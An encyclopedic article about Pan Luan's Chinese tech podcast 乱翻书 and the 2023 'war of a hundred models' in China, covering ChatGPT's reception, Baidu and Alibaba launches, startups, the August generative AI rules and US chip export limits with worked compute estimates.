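# Pan Luan's 乱翻书 podcast on ChatGPT and China's 2023 large-model rush

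## Pan Luan, his podcast and ChatGPT's arrival in China

乱翻书 (Luanfanshu) is a Chinese podcast on technology and business hosted by the commentator Pan Luan (潘乱). The largest story in its field in 2023 was the chatbot ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022, and the rush by Chinese companies, universities and institutes to release their own systems. *“百模大战”抢滩智慧未来* (郜, 2023), an article in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, reported that they had released several dozen by early July. The Chinese press called the rush 百模大战, the "war of a hundred models".

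### The podcast

Pan Luan wrote about technology before he started podcasting. The *乱翻书* page in Rephonic's podcast directory credits him with classifying apps as "single-column" or "double-column" products, roughly according to whether a feed fills the screen with one item or shows two columns of covers to choose from. The page lists *腾讯没有梦想* ("Tencent Has No Dream") as his representative work. In that 2018 essay, he argued that Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had drifted from making products to investing in other people's.

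According to its own description, the podcast is a conversation show about business, technology and history that explores how and why things happen and facts that few people notice. Its listed topics include "tech archaeology", industry observation, and how star companies innovate, compete, rise and fall. For example, a recent entry compares Meta's 2025 purchase of the AI company Manus, which ByteDance had failed to buy, with ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, which Facebook had passed up.

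Pan Luan usually talks with one to three guests, if the recent listings are typical. Recent guests include Dong Hongguang, an early Xiaomi engineer who now makes earphones with built-in cameras; Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua University assistant professor and robotics founder; and several bloggers and journalists. The notes for Xu's episode include an unattributed remark that constant access to AI conversation has made talking with real people more precious.

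The podcast's exact start date is unclear. In mid-2026 the directory Rephonic listed it as "4 years ago" but counted 261 episodes, which would take five years at one a week. Either way, the podcast was running when ChatGPT appeared. It ranked twelfth in Apple's technology chart for mainland China and also charted in Hong Kong and Singapore, so it has a real following, but Rephonic shows listener numbers only to subscribers. About 1,500 ratings averaged 3.2 out of 5. Some reviewers complained of background noise and too many long episodes, and one wrote that listening made them anxious.

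A short search of the general web found no 2023 episode that could be read in full, and no show notes or transcripts from that year. They may well exist, since Rephonic advertises transcripts to its users. Without them, it is unclear what Pan Luan or his guests thought about ChatGPT that year, or whether they discussed its dangers. The opinions below come from other people who were speaking in China or writing about it, and they show the debate taking place around the podcast's listeners.

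### What a large model is

The Chinese term 大模型 ("large model") covers any large neural network trained on broad data, but in practice it mostly means a language model. *智能之光* (胡 and 易, 2025), an introduction for economists, uses it as shorthand for "large language model".

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The numbers inside it that training adjusts are its parameters. At first they are random and the output is noise. A training program then feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's guess about the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that really comes next, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have made the right answer likelier. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In symbols, training pushes down the loss

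$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct token after seeing the ones before it. Perfect foresight would score zero. Nobody has to label the text by hand, since the text supplies its own answers, and so a developer can use a large part of the public internet.

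The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, had 175 billion parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

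After this process, a network continues text. Given a question, it may produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this with a second stage of training. In its launch text, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model built to follow instructions. For InstructGPT, people first wrote good answers for the network to imitate. They then ranked several of the network's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on conversations in much the same way.

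At launch, ChatGPT could handle follow-up questions, admit mistakes, dispute a false premise and turn down improper requests. In one launch example, a user pastes in code that does not work, and ChatGPT first asks what the code is supposed to do. OpenAI offered the service free during what it called a research preview, to collect feedback on strengths and weaknesses.

### How ChatGPT reached China

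*Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, a February 2023 issue of the newsletter Pekingnology, noted that OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China but that people there found ways around the restriction. It also cited a Nikkei Asia report, which it did not confirm, that regulators had told Tencent, Alibaba and other large companies not to give the public access. Commentary often did not distinguish between OpenAI's restriction and the reported Chinese one. Interconnected's *Will ChatGPT Make Baidu Relevant Again*, for example, described the chatbot only as blocked in China.

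A good part of the public must therefore have learned about ChatGPT second-hand. Searches for the name peaked on 7 February 2023, about ten weeks after the release, according to 胡 (2023), who gave a library lecture on ChatGPT at Sichuan University a month later. The search company Baidu announced its own chatbot that same day, and Alibaba confirmed the next day that it was testing one. On 10 February, *CBN Friday Special丨What is ChatGPT craze all about?* (Li, 2023), from a business outlet, was still explaining from scratch how to use ChatGPT. It addressed listeners who had not caught up with "the latest AI fad" and dated the release to December.

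Chinese accounts of ChatGPT's growth used worldwide figures, which don't show how many people used it in China. *ChatGPT 调研报告* (车, 杨 et al., 2023), a long internal report compiled in early March by the language-processing institute at Harbin Institute of Technology, gave a million active users after five days and 100 million after two months, the fastest growth of any consumer application up to then.

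China already had large models when ChatGPT arrived. In 2022 the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai gave its top prize to 紫东太初 (Zidong Taichu), a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei with uses in factory inspection and sign-language teaching, but few people outside the field noticed. 郜 gave two reasons why ChatGPT was received differently: ordinary users could see for themselves what it did, and it did more than they expected of AI. The first reason fits China slightly less well, because users there had to get round a restriction to try it. Specialists supported the second. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the Chinese AI company Megvii's institute, told the newspaper 文汇报 (2023) that he had been trying ChatGPT every day since its release and that it was far beyond his expectations. He cared more about its logic than about how much it knew, and he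 said it kept track of meaning over many turns, worked out difficult references and reasoned in steps.

### Search, work and new companies

Search looked like the first business at risk. 车 and colleagues expected ChatGPT to pose a huge challenge to search engines, and investors seemed to agree. 胡 told the Sichuan audience that Google had lost nearly $120 billion in market value after an error in the demonstration of its own chatbot.

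Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, took the opposite view on an earnings call in February. According to the transcript in Pekingnology, he thought a chatbot could complement or even upgrade ordinary search, and enlarge the market by bringing in users in a new way. He was talking to investors about Baidu's main source of revenue, so he had reason to sound optimistic. A Wall Street Journal column cited in the newsletter was less optimistic, and left open whether a chatbot could revive Baidu's stagnant advertising sales.

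In April, two months after Microsoft added ChatGPT's technology to Bing, Bing took 37.4 percent of desktop searches in China and Baidu 27 percent. Cheng's *Baidu, former boss of China's search engines, bashed by ChatGPT* links the two events in its headline, but this early evidence is weak. The figures cover only desktop computers, while most people in China search on their phones, and a change in share two months after a launch doesn't show what caused it.

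车 and colleagues wrote bluntly in the Harbin report that the technology might replace many people's work. The academics whose views Pekingnology translated were gentler. Yi Weidong of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared ChatGPT to a smartphone, a platform on which others would build applications for programming, writing papers, making films or designing experiments. He expected it to free people for more creative work. Hu Yong, who teaches journalism at Peking University, said AI could produce more text in less time. People still did the hard work of making a story coherent and checking whether it was true, he said, though he did not claim to know how long that would last.

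Yi's smartphone comparison implies an opening for small software companies, since anyone can write an app. Wu Hequan, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, saw less opportunity. He considered ChatGPT symbolically important but limited in application, because it needed computing power that only a few Chinese companies could afford. He advised firms to combine AI with existing industries such as manufacturing and energy instead of copying foreign chatbots. The two positions differ mainly over who would own the platform. If a few large companies rent out their models cheaply, Yi's app makers can do well even though Wu is right about the cost of training. Education firms were already starting to use the technology in their own products. 文汇报 reported in late February that NetEase Youdao was trying it in spoken-language tutoring and essay marking.

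Hu Yong credited Baidu with "comprehensive advantages" in ChatGPT-related technology in China and even the world. Yu Guoming of Beijing Normal University used nearly the same phrase and praised Baidu's four layers of chips, frameworks, models and applications. A bank analyst made the same case in an article from the news site The Paper, which *Countdown to ERNIE* (Zhang, 2023) translates. Li had described four layers on his earnings call. The shared wording suggests that the three commentators drew on a common source, quite possibly Baidu itself, though they may simply agree. It would be a mistake to count their views as three independent judgments.

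### Risks, and whether this was general AI

Chinese officials spoke warmly of the technology. At a government press conference on 24 February, a Reuters journalist asked about ChatGPT, and Chen Jiachang of the Ministry of Science and Technology replied that large language models had "already acquired certain features of general AI". General AI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual tasks and not just the one it was built for. Chen also promised a governance system to keep AI secure and controllable, and his minister, Wang Zhigang, added that China already had ethical measures for new technologies. In the answers that Pekingnology printed, neither man described a particular danger.

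车 and colleagues likewise called ChatGPT a solid step towards general AI. The Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin disagreed. *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (徐, 2023) describes it as the old chatbot combined with deep learning, with no real scientific innovation, and attributes its partial success to "brute" investment in masses of human text. Xu tested it on dialogue for literary characters and found that it copied familiar patterns of conversation without conveying a character's inner conflict. He argued that such software would mechanically reproduce, on a vast scale, the opinions of what Heidegger called *das Man*, the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without thinking. He also expected it to worsen what Sartre called bad faith, the habit of deceiving oneself.

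Xu's argument treats two separate claims as one. Even if the ingredients are old, using much more of them may produce new abilities, and such abilities were what surprised Zhang Xiangyu. The test on literary characters applies to only one version of one product. Xu's worry about secondhand opinion would be more serious if the software were good, because more people would rely on it.

The most alarmed commentators in early 2023 worried about politics. Zhou Ting and Pu Cheng of the Communication University of China, in a journal paper that Pekingnology excerpted before publication, warned that states could use ChatGPT in "cognitive warfare". ChatGPT produces large amounts of fluent text whose truth is hard to judge. They cited tests by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, in which ChatGPT wrote persuasive answers to questions loaded with conspiracy theories. They also argued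 that its training text, mostly English and mostly from rich Western countries, would entrench Western values, and that nobody could vet its answers in advance.

The paper's example was an exchange that spread on Chinese social media that February. A user had reportedly asked ChatGPT whether the United States could shoot down a Chinese civilian balloon, and it said yes. When the countries were reversed, it said no. Pekingnology's editor tried to reproduce the exchange, but ChatGPT advised against shooting down either balloon. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so this doesn't prove the original was fake, but a single screenshot is poor evidence of a settled bias. NewsGuard's tests better support the paper's general concern.

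Chinese business writers turned the same concern into a selling point. In an article that Zhang translated, the technology outlet Huxiu listed two natural advantages of a domestic chatbot: better Chinese, and compliance, since ChatGPT's answers might contain "anti-China" tendencies. Yi Weidong, too, found ChatGPT's Chinese inadequate and blamed a lack of Chinese training data. Jordan Schneider, whose newsletter published the translation, disagreed in a note beside it, writing that ChatGPT was very good at Chinese despite little human feedback in the language. He quoted Jan Leike, then an OpenAI researcher, who had written that InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages although its makers had trained it to do so almost entirely in English. Leike added that they still did not know why.

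## The 2023 launches by Baidu, Alibaba and the startups

### From Baidu's announcement to a hundred models

Baidu started ahead of most Chinese rivals. It had been developing its ERNIE language models since 2019, and on 7 February 2023 it announced a chatbot built on them, 文心一言 (Wenxin Yiyan), or Ernie Bot in English. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking the Race to Develop Generative AI Technologies in China* listed the plans of ten companies that month, several of them vague. The voice-recognition company iFlytek had no direct rival to ChatGPT, but its share price rose because investors associated it with the technology. Tencent had no specific product planned and was removing unauthorised ChatGPT copies from WeChat.

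Expectations of Ernie Bot were low, even inside Baidu. Zhang relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 9 March that employees were uneasy about the rush and that some had sold company shares. One sceptic in the Chinese media couldn't imagine that Baidu had secretly had something better than ChatGPT all along.

Robin Li presented the chatbot on 16 March, a day after news of GPT-4, OpenAI's next and much stronger model, reached China. He showed it solving mathematics problems but did not demonstrate it live. *Baidu's ERNIE* (Zhang, 2023) reports that Baidu's shares fell by nearly 6.4 percent during the livestream, and *Baidu reveals its chatbot Ernit bot* (Cui and She) reports a fall of as much as 10 percent that afternoon. Only 650 business partners had access codes at that point, so investors were mostly reacting to the presentation. The shares more than recovered the next day, once analysts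 had tried the product.

It is unclear what Pan Luan or his guests thought of the launch, or of the later arguments about startups, duplication and profit.

Alibaba presented 通义千问 (Tongyi Qianwen) on 11 April. Employees had been testing a chatbot since late March, and one of them told the business magazine Caijing that the chatbot got single-digit arithmetic wrong and added invented items to a weekly report. Alibaba meant the chatbot mainly as a way for business customers to try out the model, according to the Caijing article, which Wenxuecity reposted in April. SenseTime, best known for face recognition, had presented its own model on 10 April. iFlytek followed on 6 May and Tencent on 7 September. Tencent described its model as better than ChatGPT at writing texts of several thousand words, according to TechCentral's *Tencent debuts ChatGPT rival* (2023).

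The term 百模大战 was never an exact count. In July, 郜 wrote that the war was about to break out, while 钛媒体's *中国大模型简史03*, a history from September 2026, has it starting in the spring. The counts behind the term used different rules:

- **79 by 28 May.** TMTPost's *Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (2023) took this figure from a Chinese research report on models with more than one billion parameters. That is a low bar, since GPT-3 had 175 times as many.
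- **238 by October.** Robin Li gave this number in a speech in Shenzhen in November, without explaining what qualified.

The two counts followed different rules, so they don't show that the number tripled over the summer. Neither separates original models from adapted ones, or working products from announcements. 赵 and 刘 (2023), in a year-end review for the Global Times, cited a Beijing government white paper that credited China and the United States together with 80 percent of the world's general-purpose large models. That combined figure doesn't show how many of the models were Chinese or how good they were.

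### Why so many companies entered at once

Chinese laboratories could build very large models before ChatGPT. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented one with 1.75 trillion parameters in June 2021. Its chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, compared large models to power stations that would turn data into intelligence and supply it to other applications. But according to 网易's *中国大模型简史01* (2026), the open question in those years was what such a model should become. ChatGPT provided an answer that any executive could understand, and it also removed much of the technical risk. The Caijing article compared OpenAI to the first explorer to reach a new continent, who had shown that the destination existed, so that others could follow a fairly well-known route.

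ByteDance changed course fastest. Before ChatGPT, its AI laboratory had about 100 people working on language, fewer than ten of them on large language models. After January 2023, ByteDance made these models its priority and assembled teams in Singapore, Seattle and Beijing. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, who had stepped down as chief executive two years earlier, was reading AI papers and discussing them with staff.

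Companies saw a chance to win a market that had no leader. With OpenAI absent, the company with the best domestic model could expect large profits from search, social media and content. Companies also feared losing what they had. The Caijing article compared the situation with the previous AI boom, after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In that boom, startups such as SenseTime and Megvii had better image recognition, but the established camera makers Hikvision and Dahua kept the security market. This time, incumbents might be less safe, because the new systems could answer questions, write and program.

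ChatGPT threatened Baidu's search business but gave Alibaba an opportunity in cloud computing. A cloud company that owns a popular model can charge customers for using it and for the computers it runs on. Alibaba had promoted this idea, "model as a service", in 2022, before ChatGPT, which helps explain why it aimed its first release at businesses.

Companies could also appeal to national independence. Huang Minlie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told TMT Post in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT: China's AI Researchers React* that China needed its own foundational models because OpenAI kept its key model closed and offered access only through an interface. A supplier that can cut off access is a poor basis for an industry, so Huang's argument is a good reason to have a few strong domestic models, but not a hundred.

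### Building a model and adapting one

A hundred models were possible partly because "releasing a large model" could mean very different amounts of work. A developer could train a model from scratch, or start with parameters somebody else had trained and briefly continue the training on selected examples, which is called fine-tuning.

The rule that training compute is about six times the parameters times the tokens shows the difference in cost. Baichuan, a startup founded that spring, trained its first model from scratch, with 7 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens:

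$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5 \times 10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

That is about a sixth of what GPT-3 needed. Fine-tuning the same network on 50 million tokens, a generous set of examples, would take about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which is 24,000 times fewer and within a university group's budget.

Chinese companies had plenty of existing models to adapt. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, had been online since July 2022, and Caijing reported that ByteDance's laboratory might build on it. Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and in July it released a successor that most companies could use commercially. There were also Chinese models to build on. *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* (东, 2023) describes how a Tsinghua laboratory went from GLM-130B, a large model it had released openly in 2022, to ChatGLM-6B, a small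 chat model it released openly in March 2023.

Fine-tuning changes how a model answers much more than what it knows, so a weak base model usually produces a weak chatbot. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, was puzzled that many companies had used several million questions and got worse results than OpenAI, which he understood had needed only about 100,000 to turn GPT-3 into GPT-3.5. 张 and 杨 published his remarks in May in *环球时报专访AI业内人士*. His figure for OpenAI was second-hand, but a better base model or better-chosen examples could explain the pattern.

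Some people wanted the term "self-developed" used more strictly. Zhang Cheng told 文汇报 in October that a self-developed model had to include some innovation in the underlying technology, and that putting a new shell on somebody else's model was only an application of that model.

Yi-34B, from Kai-Fu Lee's startup 01.AI, shows how hard this standard is to apply. The Cognitive Revolution's *Inside China's AI Ecosystem* recommended its chat version to foreigners trying a Chinese model. In November 2023, outside developers noticed that Yi had the same architecture as Meta's Llama, with two components renamed. 01.AI changed the names back and said it had trained all the parameters itself. Yi was built from scratch if judged by the computing it took, but Zhang Cheng might well have refused to call it self-developed. Nearly every language model of the period used a published design, so his standard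 seems too strict for measuring effort, but it is useful for judging claims of a technical breakthrough.

### The startups

Two of the best-known new companies had founders from the previous generation of the Chinese internet. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced in February 2023 that he would put $50 million of his own money into an AI company and was recruiting. He named the company 光年之外 (Light Years Beyond). Wang Xiaochuan, who had run the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan in April.

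In early 2023, it was unclear whether startups or large companies had the better chances. Large companies had more money, chips and private data, such as shoppers' conversations with customer service, and could offer a new model to hundreds of millions of existing users. But a search company that gives direct answers may lose advertising clicks, and a model that touches every product needs many departments to cooperate. A startup has neither problem. Some startups also had an advantage that was mostly luck. Before the boom, cloud companies had so much unsold computing capacity that they signed long contracts at low fixed prices, sometimes at a loss. According to the Caijing article on Wenxuecity, this let startups already in the field get more done for less money.

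Light Years Beyond lasted about four months as an independent company. Wang Huiwen stepped back for health reasons in June, and on 29 June Meituan announced that it would buy the company for about 2.07 billion yuan (roughly $285 million). That was close to the cash the startup held, so Meituan paid very little for the technology. The sale is weak evidence about startups in general because it followed one man's illness, but it shows how much investors had staked on a founder's reputation.

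Baichuan did better at first. It released its first open-weight model in June, two months after its founding, and in October it raised $300 million from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. It was sensible for the large companies to back their own competitors, because if their own models failed they would still own part of a successful one, and a startup that trains models is also a good customer for a cloud business.

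### The August rules

For most of this period, the public had only limited access to the new chatbots. Ernie Bot required an invitation, and in early April none of the large companies had opened a text generator to everyone. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on 11 April, the day of Alibaba's launch. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August.

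The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A provider must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information where the law requires it. It must also keep its service from producing content that the state prohibits, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If illegal content appears, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

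The most important step for a launch was the security assessment. Any service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people, which clearly includes a general chatbot, had to pass one and register its algorithm with the regulator. The Measures don't describe this as a licence, but in practice companies waited for approval before opening to the public.

The regulator had softened the April draft's requirement that generated content be true and accurate. No language model could meet that requirement, because training rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true. The final version calls for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability.

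Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, more than five months after its launch event, and several others, including Baichuan, opened their chatbots at about the same time. Alibaba followed on 13 September. The rules probably delayed consumer products more than business ones, because they did not cover companies, such as banks, that used a model only for their own staff. They also favoured companies that could pay for lawyers and content reviewers, although the first group of approvals included startups.

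### Duplication and profit

Complaints about duplication began early. At a forum in Shanghai, the founder of a large-model company said the dozen or so language models of the previous months were all very similar, according to TMTPost. Robin Li went further in his November speech and called the repeated development of foundation models a huge waste of society's resources. He argued that China had hundreds of models but few applications that people wanted to use. He may have been right, but Baidu sold access to its own model and would have gained if other companies had given up on theirs.

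A rough calculation suggests that the financial waste was bearable. Zhang Xin, a co-founder of a computing company, told TMTPost that training a model like GPT-3 for a month on a cluster of a thousand chips cost over $12 million. If all 79 models in the May count had cost that much, the total would have been a little under $1 billion, spread over many companies and institutes. Most of the models were smaller and cheaper, though salaries and failed attempts would add to the total. Advanced chips were scarcer than money, and those used to train yet another similar chatbot were unavailable for training something better.

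Zhou Hongyi was more positive about the large number of models, which he called a war of ten thousand. He thought the main strength of Chinese companies was that they already had uses for the technology. On this view, a retailer's model and a security company's model may look alike in a demonstration but do different jobs. That is a good reason to have many adapted models, but a much weaker one for each company to train its own base model.

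Few of these models were earning money by the summer. Yao Wei, executive president of the cloud company Capitalonline, said in June that large models could not succeed without paying customers, however well they were trained. The voice-technology company Mobvoi had announced a model in late April and applied to list in Hong Kong on 30 May, but TMTPost found no specific revenue from large models in its prospectus. A listed company complained that its system crashed as soon as it connected to one internet giant's model. Founders of several manufacturing firms told TMTPost that they hoped to learn an AI company's methods through a joint project and then build their own teams.

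The large companies could profit from AI without selling a model. Video production made up 10 to 20 percent of what ByteDance's advertisers spent on campaigns, according to an employee quoted by Caijing, and ByteDance wanted to use AI to reduce that cost, which could bring in more advertisers. Startups had no comparable business and needed customers to pay for the model itself.

### The companies by 2026

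Baidu introduced a paid version of Ernie Bot in late 2023, then promised to make the chatbot free for everyone from 1 April 2025. Baidu had announced first, but Lim (2025), in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*, described this change as an effort to catch up with competitors. Baidu has kept developing models since then. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* covers a small open-weight model and the much larger Ernie 5, which Baidu kept closed.

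Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen became better known abroad as Qwen, largely because Alibaba let others download many versions of the model. Qwen's position is strong but not entirely settled. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding lists a 2026 article on the departure of Junyang Lin, who had led Qwen's technical work.

The startups later took different directions. Zhipu, which grew out of the Tsinghua laboratory behind ChatGLM, now calls itself Z.ai. *The Z.ai Playbook* (2025) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who compared the release of Zhipu's GLM 4.5 to "another DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese company whose cheap, capable model surprised the industry in January 2025. Zhipu and its rival MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. 01.AI, which had insisted on training its own parameters, stopped training the largest models and turned to business software, partly built on DeepSeek's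 models. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine.

Attention has also shifted. 千龙网's *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) reports that people at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's June 2026 conference were discussing self-improving AI and models of the physical world, and that the lineup of leading figures had changed. Meituan, which bought Light Years Beyond when the startup was four months old, released an open-weight model called LongCat in 2025. It is unclear how much of LongCat came from the purchase.

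## Chip limits and whether Chinese firms could catch up

It is also unknown what Pan Luan and his guests said in 2023 about chips or how far behind Chinese companies were. My Podcast Data's *Discover detailed insights for 乱翻书* lists his features on the early years of ByteDance and Kuaishou among his best-known work. He was therefore familiar with rivalry between technology companies, but that doesn't show what he thought about chips.

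Outside the podcast, people disagreed about whether China had a chip problem. 谢 (2023), a Guosen Securities analyst who was recommending Chinese internet shares that April, wrote that China had no shortfall in computing reserves and that OpenAI's head start came from its algorithms. Four months later, Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*, attributed the American advantage to more advanced semiconductors. Both could be right for a while, because a company can have enough chips today but be unable to buy more later.

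### How the chip rules worked

Developers train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. Each chip does part of the arithmetic, and the chips constantly exchange results. Training speed therefore depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast it passes data to the others.

The US Commerce Department's rules of 7 October 2022 set a threshold for each. An exporter needed a licence to send China a chip that reached both:

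- **Arithmetic.** Trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Links.** The chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions.

Nvidia's A100, the standard training chip of the time, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both conditions. Gordon recounts that about a month before the rules came out, Nvidia and its rival AMD had disclosed that the US government wanted them to stop selling China their most advanced products.

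Nvidia responded in November 2022 with the A800, a version of the A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 did not meet the export rule's second criterion, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. In 2023 the company also cut the link speed of its newer H100 to make the H800.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Arithmetic score | Links (GB per second) | Licence needed, October 2022 | Licence needed, October 2023 |
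|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |

How much did the slower links hurt? Suppose a chip spends a fraction $f$ of its time waiting for data, and each transfer now takes $r$ times as long. Training then takes

$$(1-f) + rf$$

times as long as before. For the A800, $r$ is 600/400, or 1.5. If an A100 would have spent a tenth of its time waiting, the A800 needs only 5 percent more time overall. The H800 lost more, with an $r$ of 2.25, and on the same assumption it needs 12.5 percent more. Good engineers can reduce the loss further by letting chips calculate while data is still in transit. The cut also applied only to the links inside a server, since separate networking equipment connects one server to the next. The A800 was a nuisance for Chinese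 developers but hardly a barrier.

American officials evidently reached a similar conclusion. The rules they announced on 17 October 2023 dropped the link threshold, so an arithmetic score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. The rules also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, to stop companies from getting round the limit with many small, dense chips. A week later Nvidia told investors that the government had immediately applied the restrictions to the A800 and H800, among other products. For its next China chip, the H20, Nvidia made the opposite compromise, with full-speed links but less than half of the A100's arithmetic performance.

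### What the permitted chips could do

For about eleven months, Chinese companies could legally buy a chip that calculated as fast as an A100. Training GPT-3 took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which gives a sense of how much that speed mattered.

A thousand A800s have a combined peak of $3.12 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. No cluster reaches its peak, because chips wait for data, for memory and for one another. The share of the peak that goes into useful work is called utilisation, and 30 to 40 percent was a reasonable figure for a competent team. At 40 percent:

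$$\frac{3.15 \times 10^{23}}{0.4 \times 3.12 \times 10^{17}} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

At 30 percent utilization, a Chinese company with a thousand legal chips could repeat OpenAI's 2020 training run for GPT-3 in about 39 days, and several companies had many more than a thousand. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year.

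OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than sixty times as many as GPT-3. A thousand A800s would need five years to do that. A quarter of the reported order, 25,000 chips, could do it in about 74 days at the same utilisation, though utilisation is harder to maintain on a cluster of that size. On paper, then, the largest Chinese companies could train even a model that needed as much compute as GPT-4.

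This calculation covers only a single successful run. A laboratory also needs chips for earlier experiments, failed runs and answering users' questions. A company trying to overtake OpenAI has to experiment more than a company copying it, because nobody has shown it which ideas work. By the time it has reproduced GPT-4, OpenAI is training a larger model on newer chips.

Boris Van, who covered the Chinese internet for the research firm Bernstein, thought Chinese companies could manage with chips that were moderately behind. "Two generations? That's okay," he told Gordon, but ten would be a problem. The H100 does about three times as much arithmetic as the A100. If every generation brings a similar gain, a company two generations behind needs roughly ten times as many chips for the same work, which a rich company can pay for if somebody will sell it the chips. A company ten generations behind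 needs tens of thousands of times as many. Van seems right about a lag that stays at two generations, but the American rules set a fixed limit on chip performance while Nvidia kept improving, so the lag would grow unless China made better chips.

Huawei was the main candidate to make them. Zhang Pingan, the head of its cloud business, told reporters in July 2023 that Huawei would have to rely on its own fundamental AI technology. Its Ascend 910 chip, announced in 2019, could perform up to 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, not far below the A800's peak. But American restrictions had cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer in 2020, and most AI software was written for Nvidia hardware.

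### Explanations other than chips

ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and OpenAI had been working towards it for years, so the rules can't explain why no Chinese company built a similar product first. *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT*, a December 2022 blog post on 01.me by a computer-networking researcher, was an early attempt to explain this.

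The post starts with market size. American cloud companies sell to Europe and America, while Chinese ones sell mostly at home. Software costs about the same to write however many customers use it, so the American companies have more money left for high salaries and for laboratories that don't need to earn anything soon. This fits OpenAI fairly well, since Microsoft paid for much of its computing. But Alibaba and Tencent had money too, and a GPT-3-sized training run cost about as much as a modest acquisition. Market size may explain why America had more such laboratories, but not why nobody in China was willing to make the same bet.

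The post's second argument is about that willingness. According to the post, managers in Chinese companies greet a new idea with three questions: which customer can use it, how much money it will make, and why nobody else has thought of it. The last is the most damaging, since it rules out anything original. In his interview with 张 and 杨, Zhou Hongyi of 360 said he would most like to ask OpenAI's founders why they had kept going when the market received GPT-1 and GPT-2 poorly. By the spring of 2023, the managers' questions were largely no longer an obstacle for chatbots, because ChatGPT had answered all three, but they would still matter for whatever came next.

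01.me attributes the caution partly to a culture that lacks an adventurous spirit, and contrasts it with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. This is the weakest part of the post, and the post's own evidence counts against it. Six years earlier, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had been almost the only group in China publishing at SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference. By 2022 Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and several universities were publishing there too. Six years is too short for a national character to change, so budgets and hiring are a better explanation.

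People also disagreed about data. Before ChatGPT, experts had often argued that China's huge population and the personal data it generated were an inherent advantage. 01.me likewise thought China was not short of data, while 谢 considered the richness and quantity of early data crucial. They were partly talking about different kinds of data. Shopping records help to recommend products, but training a language model takes a lot of well-written text, which was scarcer online in Chinese than in English. This shortage was probably not the main cause of the lag, because a Chinese laboratory could download the English web as easily as an American one, and OpenAI's models answered well in Chinese after training mostly on English.

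Know-how probably mattered more than chips in the short run. Training a very large model involves many small decisions that nobody writes down in full, and few people had made them before. But such knowledge spreads. Lawfare's *Can China Fast Follow on AI Forever* summarises a podcast episode that discussed how the "secret sauce" leaks from the top laboratories into newsletters, and how open models raise the standard everywhere. The hosts and guests also described China as "GPU Poor", meaning short of the chips needed to use that knowledge. If both points are right, China's disadvantage in know-how should shrink with time, but its disadvantage in chips should remain.

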